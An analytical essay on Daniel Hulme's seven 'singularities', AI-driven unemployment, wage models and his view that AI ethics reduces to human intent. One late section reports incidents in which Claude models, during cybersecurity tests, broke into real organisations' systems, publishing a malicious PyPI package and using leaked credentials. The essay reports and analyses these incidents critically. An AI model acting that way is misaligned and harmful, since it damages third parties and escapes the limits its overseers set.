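# Daniel Hulme's public views on AI risk, the economic singularity and the future of work

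## Who Daniel Hulme is and what the seven singularities are

Daniel Hulme is a computer scientist and entrepreneur in London. He founded the AI company Satalia, runs AI at the advertising group WPP, and heads Conscium, a start-up that studies machine consciousness and tests AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. His many talks typically start with practical advice to companies and end with seven "singularities", points in time beyond which nobody can foresee what the world will be like.

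As a doctoral student at University College London (UCL), Hulme wanted to model the brain of a bumblebee, which has about a million neurons, but the computers of the time could not do it. Hulme then thought that better algorithms might let artificial brains learn faster, as Hulme told the host Jon Krohn in August 2024 in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Superintelligence and the Six Singularities, with Dr. Daniel Hulme*. This idea led from bees to satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that a logical formula comes out true. Hulme's thesis, *The Path to Satisfaction* (Hulme, 2008), compared ways of translating such problems into a related kind of problem and showed that the choice of translation greatly affects how many possibilities a simple algorithm can rule out. The thesis is close to Satalia's commercial work, though it has little to do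 with economics or consciousness.

Hulme started Satalia in 2008. The company builds software that assigns staff to jobs and plans routes for delivery vans. It had more than 80 employees, and clients such as Tesco and PwC, when WPP (2021) announced that it had bought the company. The price was undisclosed, according to Research Live's *WPP acquires AI company*. Hulme stayed on as head of Satalia and also became WPP's chief AI officer. He also co-founded another AI company, Faculty, which Accenture agreed in 2026 to buy for $1 billion, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Daniel Hulme*. In 2024 he started Conscium. Hulme told AI Magazine (2026) that Conscium aims to build neuromorphic systems, which imitate the way biological brains process signals, and to verify AI agents.

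Hulme told Krohn that WPP, his employer, is a "co-founder investor" in his company Conscium. WPP is also a customer. In Startups Magazine's *Conscium launches AI agent verification platform*, WPP's technology chief, Stephan Pretorius, welcomed the company's testing platform as a way to check the agents that WPP deploys, of which it had built close to 30,000. Hulme therefore has a commercial interest when he warns companies about untested agents, because Conscium sells the test. He also presents the seven singularities to business audiences. Acquia's *Rethinking AI* (2026), for instance, advertises a keynote in which he covers types of AI application, the reasons AI projects fail, and then the singularities.

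### From black holes to a business-school checklist

In physics, a singularity is a place, such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations give infinite answers and stop being useful. Hulme explains it as a point we can't see beyond. That better fits a black hole's horizon, the boundary light can't escape from within, but futurists have used the metaphor loosely for decades.

The idea behind it is older than the name. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction author Vernor Vinge made "technological singularity" the usual term with a paper of 1993, which expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", in the words that an online essay, *The Singularities*, quotes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass audience, and it is Kurzweil whom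 Hulme credits. (Hulme is not alone in using the plural, either. The same essay proposes that singularities have happened several times already.)

Hulme's own contribution is the list of singularities. Hulme's friend, the writer Calum Chace, had coined "economic singularity" for the point at which machines do most paid human work, and people Hulme met were also talking about an end to death and about gaining or losing control of the environment. Hulme noticed that "technological", "economic" and "environmental" are all headings in PESTLE, a checklist business students learn for assessing the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces that affect a company from outside. Hulme wondered, "Is there a PESTLE of singularities?" and filled in the rest. By Hulme's account, this happened around the time of Brexit and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political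 consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

Hulme listed six singularities in the 2024 interview. By January 2026, when AI Magazine printed the list, it had seven. He had by then switched to STEEPLE, a longer version of the checklist with an extra E for "ethical". A month later, in the London lecture that became The Arts Club's *AI & Leadership* (2026), he spoke of "at least seven".

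### What each one means

Hulme told Krohn that each singularity could turn out well or badly. The economic singularity leads either to mass unemployment and unrest or to a world in which food, healthcare, education and energy cost almost nothing. The technological singularity is the point at which humans build machines far more intelligent than themselves. Those machines might share human values or pursue a goal with no regard for people. The ethical singularity comes when machines are conscious and deserve moral consideration. People might then cause suffering on a vast scale without noticing, or they might recognise such machines and perhaps give them rights, a better outcome that Hulme describes less fully.

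In the **environmental** singularity, humanity either loses or gains control of its ecosystem. Hulme thinks AI strains the planet by increasing consumption but can also make supply chains far less wasteful. Hulme told the Arts Club audience that Satalia's projects typically cut carbon by 25% and free up a lot of capacity. Hulme also told AI Magazine that AI, applied well across supply chains, could "easily halve" the energy needed to run the planet.

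The 25% saving is plausible for delivery routes, where a good algorithm can beat a human planner by a wide margin. Saving half of the world's energy is harder to justify, because better routing does not heat a house or smelt steel, and even a 25% saving on everything would fall short of half. The remark about capacity is also awkward, because a firm that needs less fuel per parcel may deliver more parcels, which would cancel some of the saving. Hulme does call the hopeful outcome "a big if", which seems a fairer summary than "easily".

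The **political singularity** is the point at which people either can or cannot verify what is true. Hulme cites a 2024 case in which somebody made a deepfake of WPP's then chief executive and tried to set up a meeting with it to commit fraud. He thinks the problem can be solved if governments adopt the right policies.

Hulme may well be right about that kind of fraud, since a company can insist on checking a caller's identity by a second route. But he conflates whether a video is authentic with whether the claims in it are true. A digital signature can show who made a video and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the politician in it is telling the truth about the crime figures. Much political misinformation consists of false claims like this in genuine material.

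In the **legal** singularity, surveillance becomes so widespread that whoever controls it can predict and steer people's behavior. Hulme compares it to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He says that understanding people deeply has legitimate uses, which is the closest he comes to describing a good outcome, but that states or "bad actors" could use the same ability to gain wealth and power.

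Lawyers use "legal singularity" to mean something else. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2016 that data and prediction would eventually remove the uncertainty from law, so that anyone could know in advance how a court would rule. *What is the "AI singularity?"*, from Hulme's company Satalia, mixes the two meanings. It begins its account of the legal singularity with surveillance and privacy, then goes on to AI that drafts and enforces the law.

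Hulme's job matters more to this singularity than to the other six. He told the Arts Club audience that marketing is "in the business of influence", and AI is getting very good at influencing people. WPP bought InfoSum, a platform on which companies combine their customer data with that of media owners and data suppliers, partly to train AI models (WPP, 2025). WPP presents the platform as protecting privacy, and Hulme says that WPP influences people "safely and responsibly". That may be true, but Hulme locates the danger in bad actors and so says little about lawful persuasion by ordinary companies, which will probably be the most common use of these tools.

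Hulme's own company, Satalia, has done something similar on a small scale. In the same lecture, he described how, about twelve years earlier, it had used employees' digital traces to map their relationships, skills and influence. The map could expose secret couples and identify people who were going to leave before they knew it themselves. Hulme said the purpose was to match people with work that suited their values, and conceded that it raised "lots of interesting ethical questions".

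The **social** singularity is the point at which humanity cures death. Hulme also calls it the "methuselarity", a term from the work of Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing. He explains the idea with a car, which never breaks down if you keep repairing the damage. Suppose a treatment gives a sixty-year-old twenty more healthy years. If researchers use those years to find a treatment worth another thirty, the patient is still alive to receive it, and so on. De Grey (2004) asked in *Escape Velocity* what a society with potentially limitless lifespans should prepare for. In *The Singularity and the Methuselarity*, an essay in Bushko (2009), he places the methuselarity at the point after which treatments can improve ever more slowly and still keep the risk of age-related death from rising.

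That is a claim about ageing, and Hulme's "cure death" goes further, because people who do not age can still die in accidents. The claim is also far from certain, and the historian Michael Bess, in *Strategies for Radically Increasing the Human Healthspan*, calls it an intriguing hypothesis that relies on a great many optimistic assumptions. Hulme admits that this singularity is outside his expertise, but he has made a small bet on it by paying about five dollars a week to a company that will freeze its customers when they die, although no one yet knows how to thaw them.

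Hulme says here that education and relationships would change, but he describes no bad outcome. Krohn offered one, suggesting that people who could live forever might never dare to go outside.

### Points in time, or a list of trends?

Hulme defines a singularity as a point that we cannot see beyond, but few of the seven seem to fit that definition. Privacy and trust in what people see online, for example, have been visibly declining for years. Hulme partly accepts this, saying that we may already be living in some of the singularities and that the political one has arguably arrived. But people who are living past a point can see what is there. Others also use the word loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and was looking forward to the rest of it. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected his claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in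 the singularity' with AI*.

The technological singularity best fits the name, because machines that build better machines could make it sudden. The economic singularity has a definite threshold, the point at which machines do most of the work, though an economy could take forty years to cross it. In Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), de Grey calls the escape-velocity idea similar to the Singularity "though subtly different". He expects progress against ageing to be incremental. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Purposeful, Frugal and Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Hulme treats consciousness as a spectrum with no on-off switch. If he is right, the ethical singularity may have no single moment when machines begin to matter morally.

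The checklist probably explains a lot of this. Analysts normally use it for gradual change. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes the five-letter version, STEEP, as a way to survey "possible drivers of future change". Cardiff University's *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* sorts 25 trends under the same five headings and stresses that none of them operates in isolation. Hulme instead puts exactly one event under each heading. The number of singularities grew by one when the acronym gained a letter, and if Hulme had started from STEEP there might have been five. The seven are also not really parallel, because a superintelligence, if one arrived, could bring on most of the others within a few years.

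Listing one event per heading also leaves gaps. The obvious one is concentration of power, the possibility that whoever owns the most capable AI no longer needs anyone else's consent. It belongs under "political", but Hulme uses that heading for truth, and Satalia's post uses it for AI systems that make policy without elections. Under the legal singularity, Hulme does mention that bad actors might use surveillance to accumulate wealth and power. In 2024 he was hopeful about the wider problem because companies such as Meta were giving their models away, which he said put the power "in the hands of everybody". But giving models away doesn't determine who owns the computers needed to run the best ones.

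War is also missing from the seven singularities. When Krohn brought up armies and the death toll of the twentieth century, Hulme replied about curiosity. The omission is partly deliberate. Hulme sorts AI risks into micro, malicious and macro, and the singularities are the macro risks. He classes engineered pathogens and cyberattacks as malicious risks, which he treats as a matter for governments. But governments would be the ones fighting a war between two states that both use AI, so it makes little sense to leave that problem to them.

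### How could Hulme know?

In the 2024 interview, a listener named Solomon Kahn, who runs a technology company, asked how much being an AI expert qualifies anyone to predict society after superintelligence. He said that "all the singularity people" seemed to be making wild guesses. Krohn then asked how thinking about a singularity helps if nobody can see past it.

Hulme largely agreed. "I try to give people the boundaries of what could happen," he said, without claiming to know which outcome will occur. He said he was somewhat qualified to forecast how the technology will develop, but not how it will affect society. He added that people should be careful about listening to those who build the technology, and that historians, psychologists and philosophers should be included in the discussion.

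It's a good answer, and more modest than most. Satalia's post is similarly modest in calling the singularities "thought experiments", though it ends by inviting readers to speak to a Satalia adviser. The list can be useful as a set of questions for a board of directors even if Hulme can't predict the future.

Hulme does not always stay within this limit, though. Halving the world's energy use is a prediction about society, and so is the "explosion" of new opportunities for work that Hulme expected, in the same interview, over the following ten years. Saying that the future lies somewhere between mass unemployment and abundance, or between a world with no shared truth and one where everybody can check everything, is also a prediction. It requires knowing how far things could go in each direction, which someone who really could not see past a singularity would not know. Naming only the two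 extremes also makes it easy to overlook outcomes in between, such as one where a bank can authenticate every call it receives but a pensioner can't.

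## The economic singularity: mass unemployment or abundance

The economic singularity is Hulme's favourite of the seven singularities and, according to AI Magazine, the one that troubles him most. Hulme's threshold for it is the automation of most human labour. Calum Chace, who coined the term, set a stricter threshold in a Forbes article, defining it as the point at which the great majority of people can no longer find any job (Chace, 2025). Machines already do most of the work that people did in 1800, when a large share of them farmed, yet most adults still have jobs. An economy could therefore pass Hulme's threshold, but not Chace's, without a rise in unemployment.

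### Why machines that think might be different

Economists have two standard replies to the fear of mass unemployment. They say that automation has gone on for centuries without causing it, and that the fear rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machines make shirts cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, which creates work for the people who make them.

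Chace accepts both points about the past. But he argues that most past automation replaced muscle, while AI replaces thinking as well. The economy may go on creating new jobs, but in his view there is no reason why humans rather than machines must do them. His example is the horse, which had only muscle to offer. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today. This seems a good reply to the economists, whose argument shows that there will be demand for work but not that humans will do it.

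Chace expects unemployment to rise suddenly rather than gradually. As long as machines cannot do some jobs, he expects people to move into those, changing jobs faster and faster, until the remaining jobs disappear almost at once. Hulme has the more conventional worry that firms will cut jobs faster than the economy can rebalance, leading to unrest.

Chace's version is harder to check, because he and his opponents would both predict full employment today. *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, which appeared on Chace's website in 2026, concedes that the largest economies are close to full employment, but replies that there was no data about international air travel in 1908 either. That's true, but people had already seen aeroplanes fly by then. The nearest equivalent evidence for Chace's prediction would be a clear rise in how often people have to change occupation, which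 statisticians could look for now.

### Ten good years, or five

Hulme told the Super Data Science Podcast in August 2024 that AI would displace and disrupt jobs over the next ten years. He said it would also act "like a new energy source" and bring an explosion of innovations and new ways for people to contribute. He added that nobody really knows what they are talking about when they predict more than ten years ahead.

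In the same interview Hulme said that superintelligence could arrive in 2030. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Ten years from 2024 is 2034, so for about four of those years people would be finding new kinds of work in a world with machines "a million times smarter" than they are. Slow adoption might make the forecasts compatible. In Satalia's *The "now and next" of enterprise AI*, an undated interview, Hulme says that companies typically spend several years applying a new technology to the wrong problems. He also pointed out to Krohn that a language model can't cut hair, but a superintelligence should be able to design a robot that can.

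By February 2026 Hulme had changed both numbers. In the London lecture, he said the boom in new companies and innovations would last "at least for the next five years", and that superintelligence might come within five years too. This change removes most of the contradiction, but his forecast now amounts to saying that people will find new work until machines outclass them. Chace, who thinks 2040 is a reasonable date for the economic singularity, seems to expect it a few years before superintelligence. If he is right about the order and superintelligence arrives within five years, the boom will end sooner than Hulme predicts.

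### How goods might become free

Hulme's argument for abundance has four steps:

1. The pressure to cut costs and raise profits makes firms automate whole jobs as soon as they can.
2. Taking human labour out of food, healthcare, education and energy brings their cost down to almost nothing.
3. Everybody gets the benefit, so people can be born into a world where they never need paid work.
4. People who no longer have to earn a living choose to do something useful for others.

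In the London lecture, Hulme added that this means goods becoming so cheap that they are free, not taxing the rich and giving to the poor. Chace, who shares the hope, says that labour is the largest cost in most products and that solar power will push the cost of energy close to zero.

An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose a box of groceries sells for £10.

| | Today | After automation |
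|---|---|---|
| Labour, or the machines that replace it | £5.00 | £0.50 |
| Energy | £1.00 | £0.10 |
| Materials | £2.00 | £1.00 |
| Rent on land and buildings | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Price | £10.00 | £3.60 |

Machines do the work for a tenth of what the workers were paid, and energy costs almost nothing. Materials halve in price because half of what the grocer paid for them covered suppliers' labour. Rent stays the same because automation doesn't create land, so it now makes up more than half of the final price.

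This is a large gain for anyone with an income. A family that buys five boxes a week would pay £18 instead of £50. But a family with no income couldn't afford the boxes at £18, or even at £1.80.

The discussion paper accepts that land and raw materials will still cost something, and adds that zero prices would be undesirable anyway because prices discourage waste. Chace's model for free goods is Spotify, and he wants equivalents for clothing and construction, which he calls "Clothify" and "Constructify". But Constructify would need free land to build on, whereas copying a song costs almost nothing.

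### What has happened to jobs so far

Hulme says that Satalia's systems have been freeing people from mundane tasks for about twenty years and that those people "have not lost their jobs". He gives no figures, but the claim may well be true. However, Satalia's software mostly plans and schedules work that people still do, such as driving a van along a better route, so its record is a weak test of whether AI causes unemployment.

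The claim also leaves out people a firm never hires. Satalia once built an audit firm a scheduling system that could have raised the billable hours of 5,000 auditors by 12%. A firm with such a system can take on 12% more work, or do the same work with about 11% fewer auditors. It can reduce the number of auditors without sacking anybody by recruiting fewer graduates.

In the London lecture, Hulme said that firms able to automate whole jobs will probably stop hiring, and that he knows a lot of companies whose explicit goal is to halve their workforce over the next few years. That is hard to reconcile with a boom, unless new companies hire on the same scale.

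The workforce of Hulme's employer, WPP, shrank by about 12% between June 2024 and June 2026. WPP had 111,000 staff in June 2024, according to Morningstar's *WPP posts 70% half-year profit slump, halves dividend amid job cuts*. WPP's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives 104,083 for June 2025 and 97,388 for June 2026. dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026) says the company plans to cut up to 1,000 more jobs by the end of the year.

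WPP's average headcount fell by 8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but AI is probably not the main reason. WPP had lost large accounts, including Coca-Cola's North American business, as Birchall (2026) recounts in *WPP's sweeping restructure could save £500 million*. Its revenue, net of costs that it passes through to clients, fell by 5.6% over the same period, so lost business could explain most of the fall in headcount. AI does play some part, though. Marie-Claire Barker, one of WPP's two chief people officers, told Birchall that further cuts would fall mainly on HR and finance, as the company streamlines its back office and automates tasks with AI.

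Martin Sorrell, who built WPP and now runs its rival S4 Capital, is blunter. In June 2026 he said it would be "disingenuous" to deny that AI will displace jobs in advertising (Koopman, 2026, *S4 Capital cuts jobs as Sorrell predicts 'fewer people' in advertising*). He expects fewer art directors, copywriters, media planners and buyers, and fewer jobs overall. S4's workforce had fallen from roughly 7,000 to 6,200 in a year, but its clients were also spending less, so the drop isn't clear evidence of AI displacing jobs either.

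AI may be affecting advertising earlier than other industries. Hulme says AI can make content 10 or 100 times faster, while algorithms typically improve the storage and transport of physical goods by 5 to 15%. If so, the new work will have to come from other industries, or from companies that do not exist yet.

### How fast machines are learning the work

Headcounts lag behind what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index measures AI's abilities more directly by giving agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

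The top agent score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), a more than sixfold increase in nine months.

But even the best agent may not have been cheaper than a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July test capped spending on the best model at $150 a project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. If 40% of attempts were acceptable, the cost would be $375 at the same spending. A client would still need the skill to tell which results were acceptable. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed nearly three times as much of one model's work as human judges did.

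Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us* that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession. That would be true even at 40%, but at this pace Hulme was probably right to stop promising ten years.

### Why wages could fall even if jobs remain

Even if humans keep some jobs, the jobs may not pay enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, considers an AI that can replace humans in every kind of work. He starts from a standard model in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital (K), meaning things like factories and roads:

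Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, this wage falls as the supply of labour, L, grows, and L includes AI workers. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies L by ten while nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%.

Other things would change too. AI could help build factories, and if a and b add up to 1, ten times the capital would bring wages back to where they were. AI could also speed up invention, which raises A. For these reasons, Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years.

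The problem is that the supply of some inputs, such as land, is fixed. Once the model includes land, a and b add up to less than 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, ten times the labour and ten times the capital still leave wages 21% lower, and technology has to keep improving to make up the difference. Barnett expects the improvements to run out eventually. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of workers' food, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. AI workers need only energy, so that lower limit on wages would disappear.

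Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. Two parties gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, if each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Barnett agrees that this would leave people with work, but the principle doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to buy food.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are guesses, not results from the model. The mechanism is more useful than the odds because it bears directly on Hulme's second step. If growing numbers of AIs compete with farms for land, food could become more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper. The £2 of rent in the grocery box would then rise.

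Barnett is not predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. That makes it crucial who owns the machines.

### Who would get the savings

Hulme says little about whether firms would pass the savings from automation on to customers, which leaves a gap in the argument for abundance. Firms automate to raise profits as well as to cut costs, and they pass savings on only if competition forces them to. WPP aims to save £500 million a year by 2028 and says the money will support reinvestment in its own growth. Its spending on staff incentives more than doubled to £130 million in the first half of 2026. WPP's savings seem unlikely to make groceries cheaper, though one struggling advertising company doesn't represent the world economy.

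In the Satalia interview, Hulme suggests that businesses with shareholders might no longer exist in a world of free goods. That would solve the problem, but he doesn't explain why shareholders would give up what they own.

Chace is franker. He says a world without jobs will need "massive redistribution" from the owners of the machines, and calls this a hard problem. He hopes the owners would accept heavy taxes, because otherwise everyone else would starve and the owners would have no customers. This isn't very convincing, because people whose machines can make everything could produce for themselves and trade with one another.

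Chace's better argument about abundance is that cheaper goods lower the tax needed to support everybody. In the grocery example, the government would have to raise £18 a week for each family instead of £50. It would still have to raise that money, and a country with no large AI companies might have nobody to tax.

### What people would do all day

Hulme's evidence on life without work comes largely from acquaintances. He knows many people without jobs and says most are not sitting at home bored and depressed. He says those who have become "independently wealthy" find another car or bedroom a burden. When he asks people what they would do if everything were free, they mention golf, travel and family, but "if you keep pushing people hard enough" they say they want to contribute to humanity.

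This is weak evidence. A rich person who has stopped working has money and usually chose to stop, while a copywriter who has just lost a job may have had neither the money nor the choice. And if people give an answer only after a lot of pushing, they may be giving it because they were pushed.

Hulme cites studies without naming them. In 2024 he cited some that found Americans feel economically free with about $700,000 in the bank, a level of security that few people have. In May 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, he cited others suggesting that people freed from the daily grind prefer creativity and contribution to possessions.

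Chace has somewhat better evidence. He cites a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people, in which only 20% reported a meaningful connection to their jobs, and points out that aristocrats, well-off pensioners and children all live happily without jobs. This is fairly persuasive evidence that people don't need jobs to be happy. But all three groups have somebody or something paying for them, and aristocrats generally did not devote themselves to helping humanity. Chace himself expects some people to turn to drink and drugs.

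According to the discussion paper, numerous experiments with cash payments did people more good than harm. This is also encouraging, although people in these trials usually know the money will stop, and their neighbours still go to work.

How people use the time that AI frees matters to Hulme because his idea of "protopia" depends on it. Chace credits the word, which means a society that keeps getting a little better, to the writer Kevin Kelly. Hulme prefers it to utopia, which nobody would agree on. In his version, AI makes goods cheaper, which frees people to come up with innovations, which free other people in turn. If machines do all the work, though, perhaps it doesn't matter much whether people innovate or play golf, because the world could support many people who do neither paid work nor research.

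This idea is attractive as long as human innovations are worth something. Once machines are better than people at every kind of paid work, they will also be better at inventing. People might then contribute mainly through company and care, as in one of Hulme's examples, where someone uses AI to connect isolated older people with people who want to learn from them.

### Hulme's ideas for the transition

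The most ambitious of these ideas is to replace fixed jobs with small pieces of work. AI would learn what each person can do and recommend tasks, first within a company and eventually across the planet. In *Dr Daniel Hulme, CEO of Satalia*, a podcast with Foster-Fletcher, Hulme went further and imagined a world that "doesn't have companies anymore", with a marketplace of micropayments.

This might help while there is work that people can't find. But it is a strange defence against automation, because dividing a job into self-contained tasks makes them easier to give to a machine. The Remote Labor Index consists of self-contained projects with a clear brief, which is why Brand and Burnham doubt that success on them would carry over to whole professions. Hulme also doesn't say who would provide sick pay or a pension to somebody with forty employers.

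Another idea is to pay for things with something other than money. In January 2022 Hulme gave Hunt and Fluet, of the law firm Lewis Silkin, the example of a customer who spends a thirty-minute haircut doing a task for an organisation, which in effect pays for the haircut. Hulme said people already use Google without paying because they give it their attention and data. But the customer in his example is still doing a short job for pay. If a machine can do the task for a penny, the organisation has little reason to pay more than a penny towards the haircut. Paying with attention and data has a similar weakness, because advertisers want to reach people who have money to spend.

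Hulme also hopes that companies will give their innovations away out of self-interest. He said in 2024 that Meta can afford to release its language models because its business doesn't depend on selling them, and that it gains data and talent in return. He said Google and Microsoft could lose revenue by doing the same. A supermarket could also lose revenue by giving away the food it sells. Free designs are still useful, but anyone building a tractor from a free design would have to pay for the steel.

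Hulme presents basic income and a four-day week only as ways to ease the effects of job losses. Moving from five days to four would spread the same work over 25% more people, or keep the same number employed if the amount of work fell by 20%. If machines did half the work, the same approach would require a two-and-a-half-day week. And if weekly pay stays the same in a four-day week, each hour costs the employer 25% more, which is another reason to automate.

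Basic income would reach people whom nobody employs, but it needs the kind of taxation that Hulme says abundance can do without. The discussion paper argues that while goods still cost real money, a basic income is either too low to live on or too expensive to provide. Governments spent trillions during the pandemic on supporting people who could not work, and the paper judges that they couldn't have kept it up much longer. A decent income for everyone might be affordable after full automation, but people who lose their jobs before then are the worst off, in years that Hulme expects to be good.

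## Risks from AI in use today: ethics, testing and regulation

Micro risks concern whether a company can deploy a particular system safely. They are separate from the macro risks (the singularities) and the malicious ones, which Hulme leaves to governments. His advice on micro risks starts from the deliberately provocative claim that "there's no such thing as AI ethics".

### Why Hulme says there is no AI ethics

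Hulme made this claim to Hunt and Fluet in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and was still making it at The Arts Club four years later. Hulme argues that ethics is about judging intent, and only humans have intent. A person decides to maximise profit or shorten delivery routes, then builds a system to do it. If the system is biased or causes harm elsewhere, Hulme calls that a safety problem. "You've designed a system that you don't know how it behaves," Hulme says in European Business Magazine's *AI with Purpose*. On this view, moral blame falls on the people who set the goal, and ethicists had ways of scrutinising human goals long before AI.

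This view has some merit, since a company can't excuse cheating its customers by saying that an algorithm did it. The University of Southampton's *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* is also sceptical of AI ethics as a discipline, arguing that there is no ethics of hammers or differential equations either, though it accepts that developing AI has an ethical dimension. The one question Hulme accepts as AI ethics is whether it would be right to switch off a conscious machine, if somebody built one.

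Hulme's example of an ordinary ethical problem is a ride-hailing firm that learns, by using AI, that people with a low phone battery will pay more to get home. The firm could then choose to raise their fares, and Hulme thinks that choice is where the wrong would lie.

But the firm might never make the choice. Suppose its pricing system uses battery level as one of hundreds of inputs and tests different fares. Riders on 5% battery accept £18 as readily as everyone else accepts £15, so the system charges them £18. The managers asked only for more revenue, and none of them knows that battery level affects the fare. The firm is still exploiting its riders, although nobody intended it to.

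### Blame without intent

The familiar ethical concept for such cases is negligence. We blame a drunk driver who hits someone without meaning to, because the harm was foreseeable. The managers could have foreseen that a system told to maximise revenue would find customers' weak moments. Hulme describes a safety problem as a system whose designer doesn't know how it behaves, which is also a fairly good description of negligence.

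Hulme could accept all of this, since humans are still to blame. His claim would then be that AI needs ordinary ethics rather than a special kind. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating bias as purely an engineering matter.

Hulme gave another example in the London lecture. People tend to like and trust those who look and sound like them, so an AI left free to optimise marketing could end up with "you selling to you". That might be good for business but could reinforce bigotry and social bubbles. This is hard to call an engineering fault, because the system would be doing what it was built to do. Somebody has to decide whether social bubbles are bad and how many sales are worth losing to avoid them.

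The example is also a problem for a theory based on intent, because thousands of advertisers, each with a harmless aim, could together produce the bubbles. Mühlhoff (2025) argues that ethics should stop centring everything on the individual moral agent and should also question power structures, an argument that seems particularly apt for advertising.

Bias raises the same difficulty, because there are several ways to measure it. Suppose a lender's system flags applicants it expects to default. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of those who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

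| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The system looks fair on the first two measures, yet a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused a loan as one in group B. Another system might catch the same 80% of defaulters and wrongly flag 10% of reliable applicants in both groups. But then 89% of the people it flagged in group A would default, compared with 67% in group B, so the lender would be rejecting applicants in group B on weaker evidence. As long as the groups default at different rates and the system raises some false alarms, it can't equalise all three measures.

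An engineer can build either system, but choosing between them is a value judgement. Deciding what counts as "safe" is also a value judgement. An article from UC San Diego notes that there are many ways to evaluate driving safety, and the car that best protects its passengers may not be the one that best protects pedestrians.

A company that treats bias as an engineering problem will probably leave it to engineers, who may choose a measure without realising that they have made a moral choice. The Edinburgh Futures Institute objects that no safety-critical field has ever learned more about safety by drawing on a narrower range of expertise. Hulme wants historians and philosophers to help with the singularities, and they would be useful in dealing with bias too.

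### What the Claude break-ins mean for the argument

The premise that AIs have no intent of their own has also become harder to defend. The AI company Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

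The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

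Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly how Hulme's theory would classify them. By September it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about harm, though no human had intended either behavior.

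Hulme can fairly reply that pursuing a given goal recklessly is different from forming one's own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Humans had also made mistakes, since none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

That is right about the final goal, but nobody told Mythos 5 to publish malware, and it chose that step itself. If a salesman bribes a client to meet a target, we say that he intended the bribe, even though his boss set the target. Perhaps real intent requires consciousness, in which case Hulme may still be right that Claude has none. But a company that wants to know what its agents might do needs to think about the steps they could choose, whether or not it calls those steps intentional. Hulme's preferred definition of intelligence, "goal-directed adaptive behaviour", also supports looking at those steps.

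The incident is also hard to place in Hulme's three classes of risk. Publishing a malicious package is a cyberattack, which Hulme would leave to governments, but no bad actor was involved. The causes were a badly set-up test and a reckless model, which are micro risks.

In 2024 Hulme told the Super Data Science Podcast that his company, Conscium, was planning an app called Moral Me, to which people would submit moral dilemmas, such as whether to give a business-class upgrade to a neighbour who has never had one. Conscium would then compare language models' answers with people's, as one way to "test the morality of AI". Hulme expected people's answers to vary with age, religion and circumstances, so somebody would have to decide whose answers count.

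### Four questions before deployment

Hulme's practical advice is better than the theory behind it. Before putting a system into use, Hulme asks:

1. Is the intent appropriate?
2. Can the algorithm be explained?
3. What happens if it succeeds too well?
4. Has it been tested?

The third question is the most distinctive, because engineers usually plan for failure. Asking it would bring up both the battery surcharge and the social bubbles, which don't appear as failures in a sales report.

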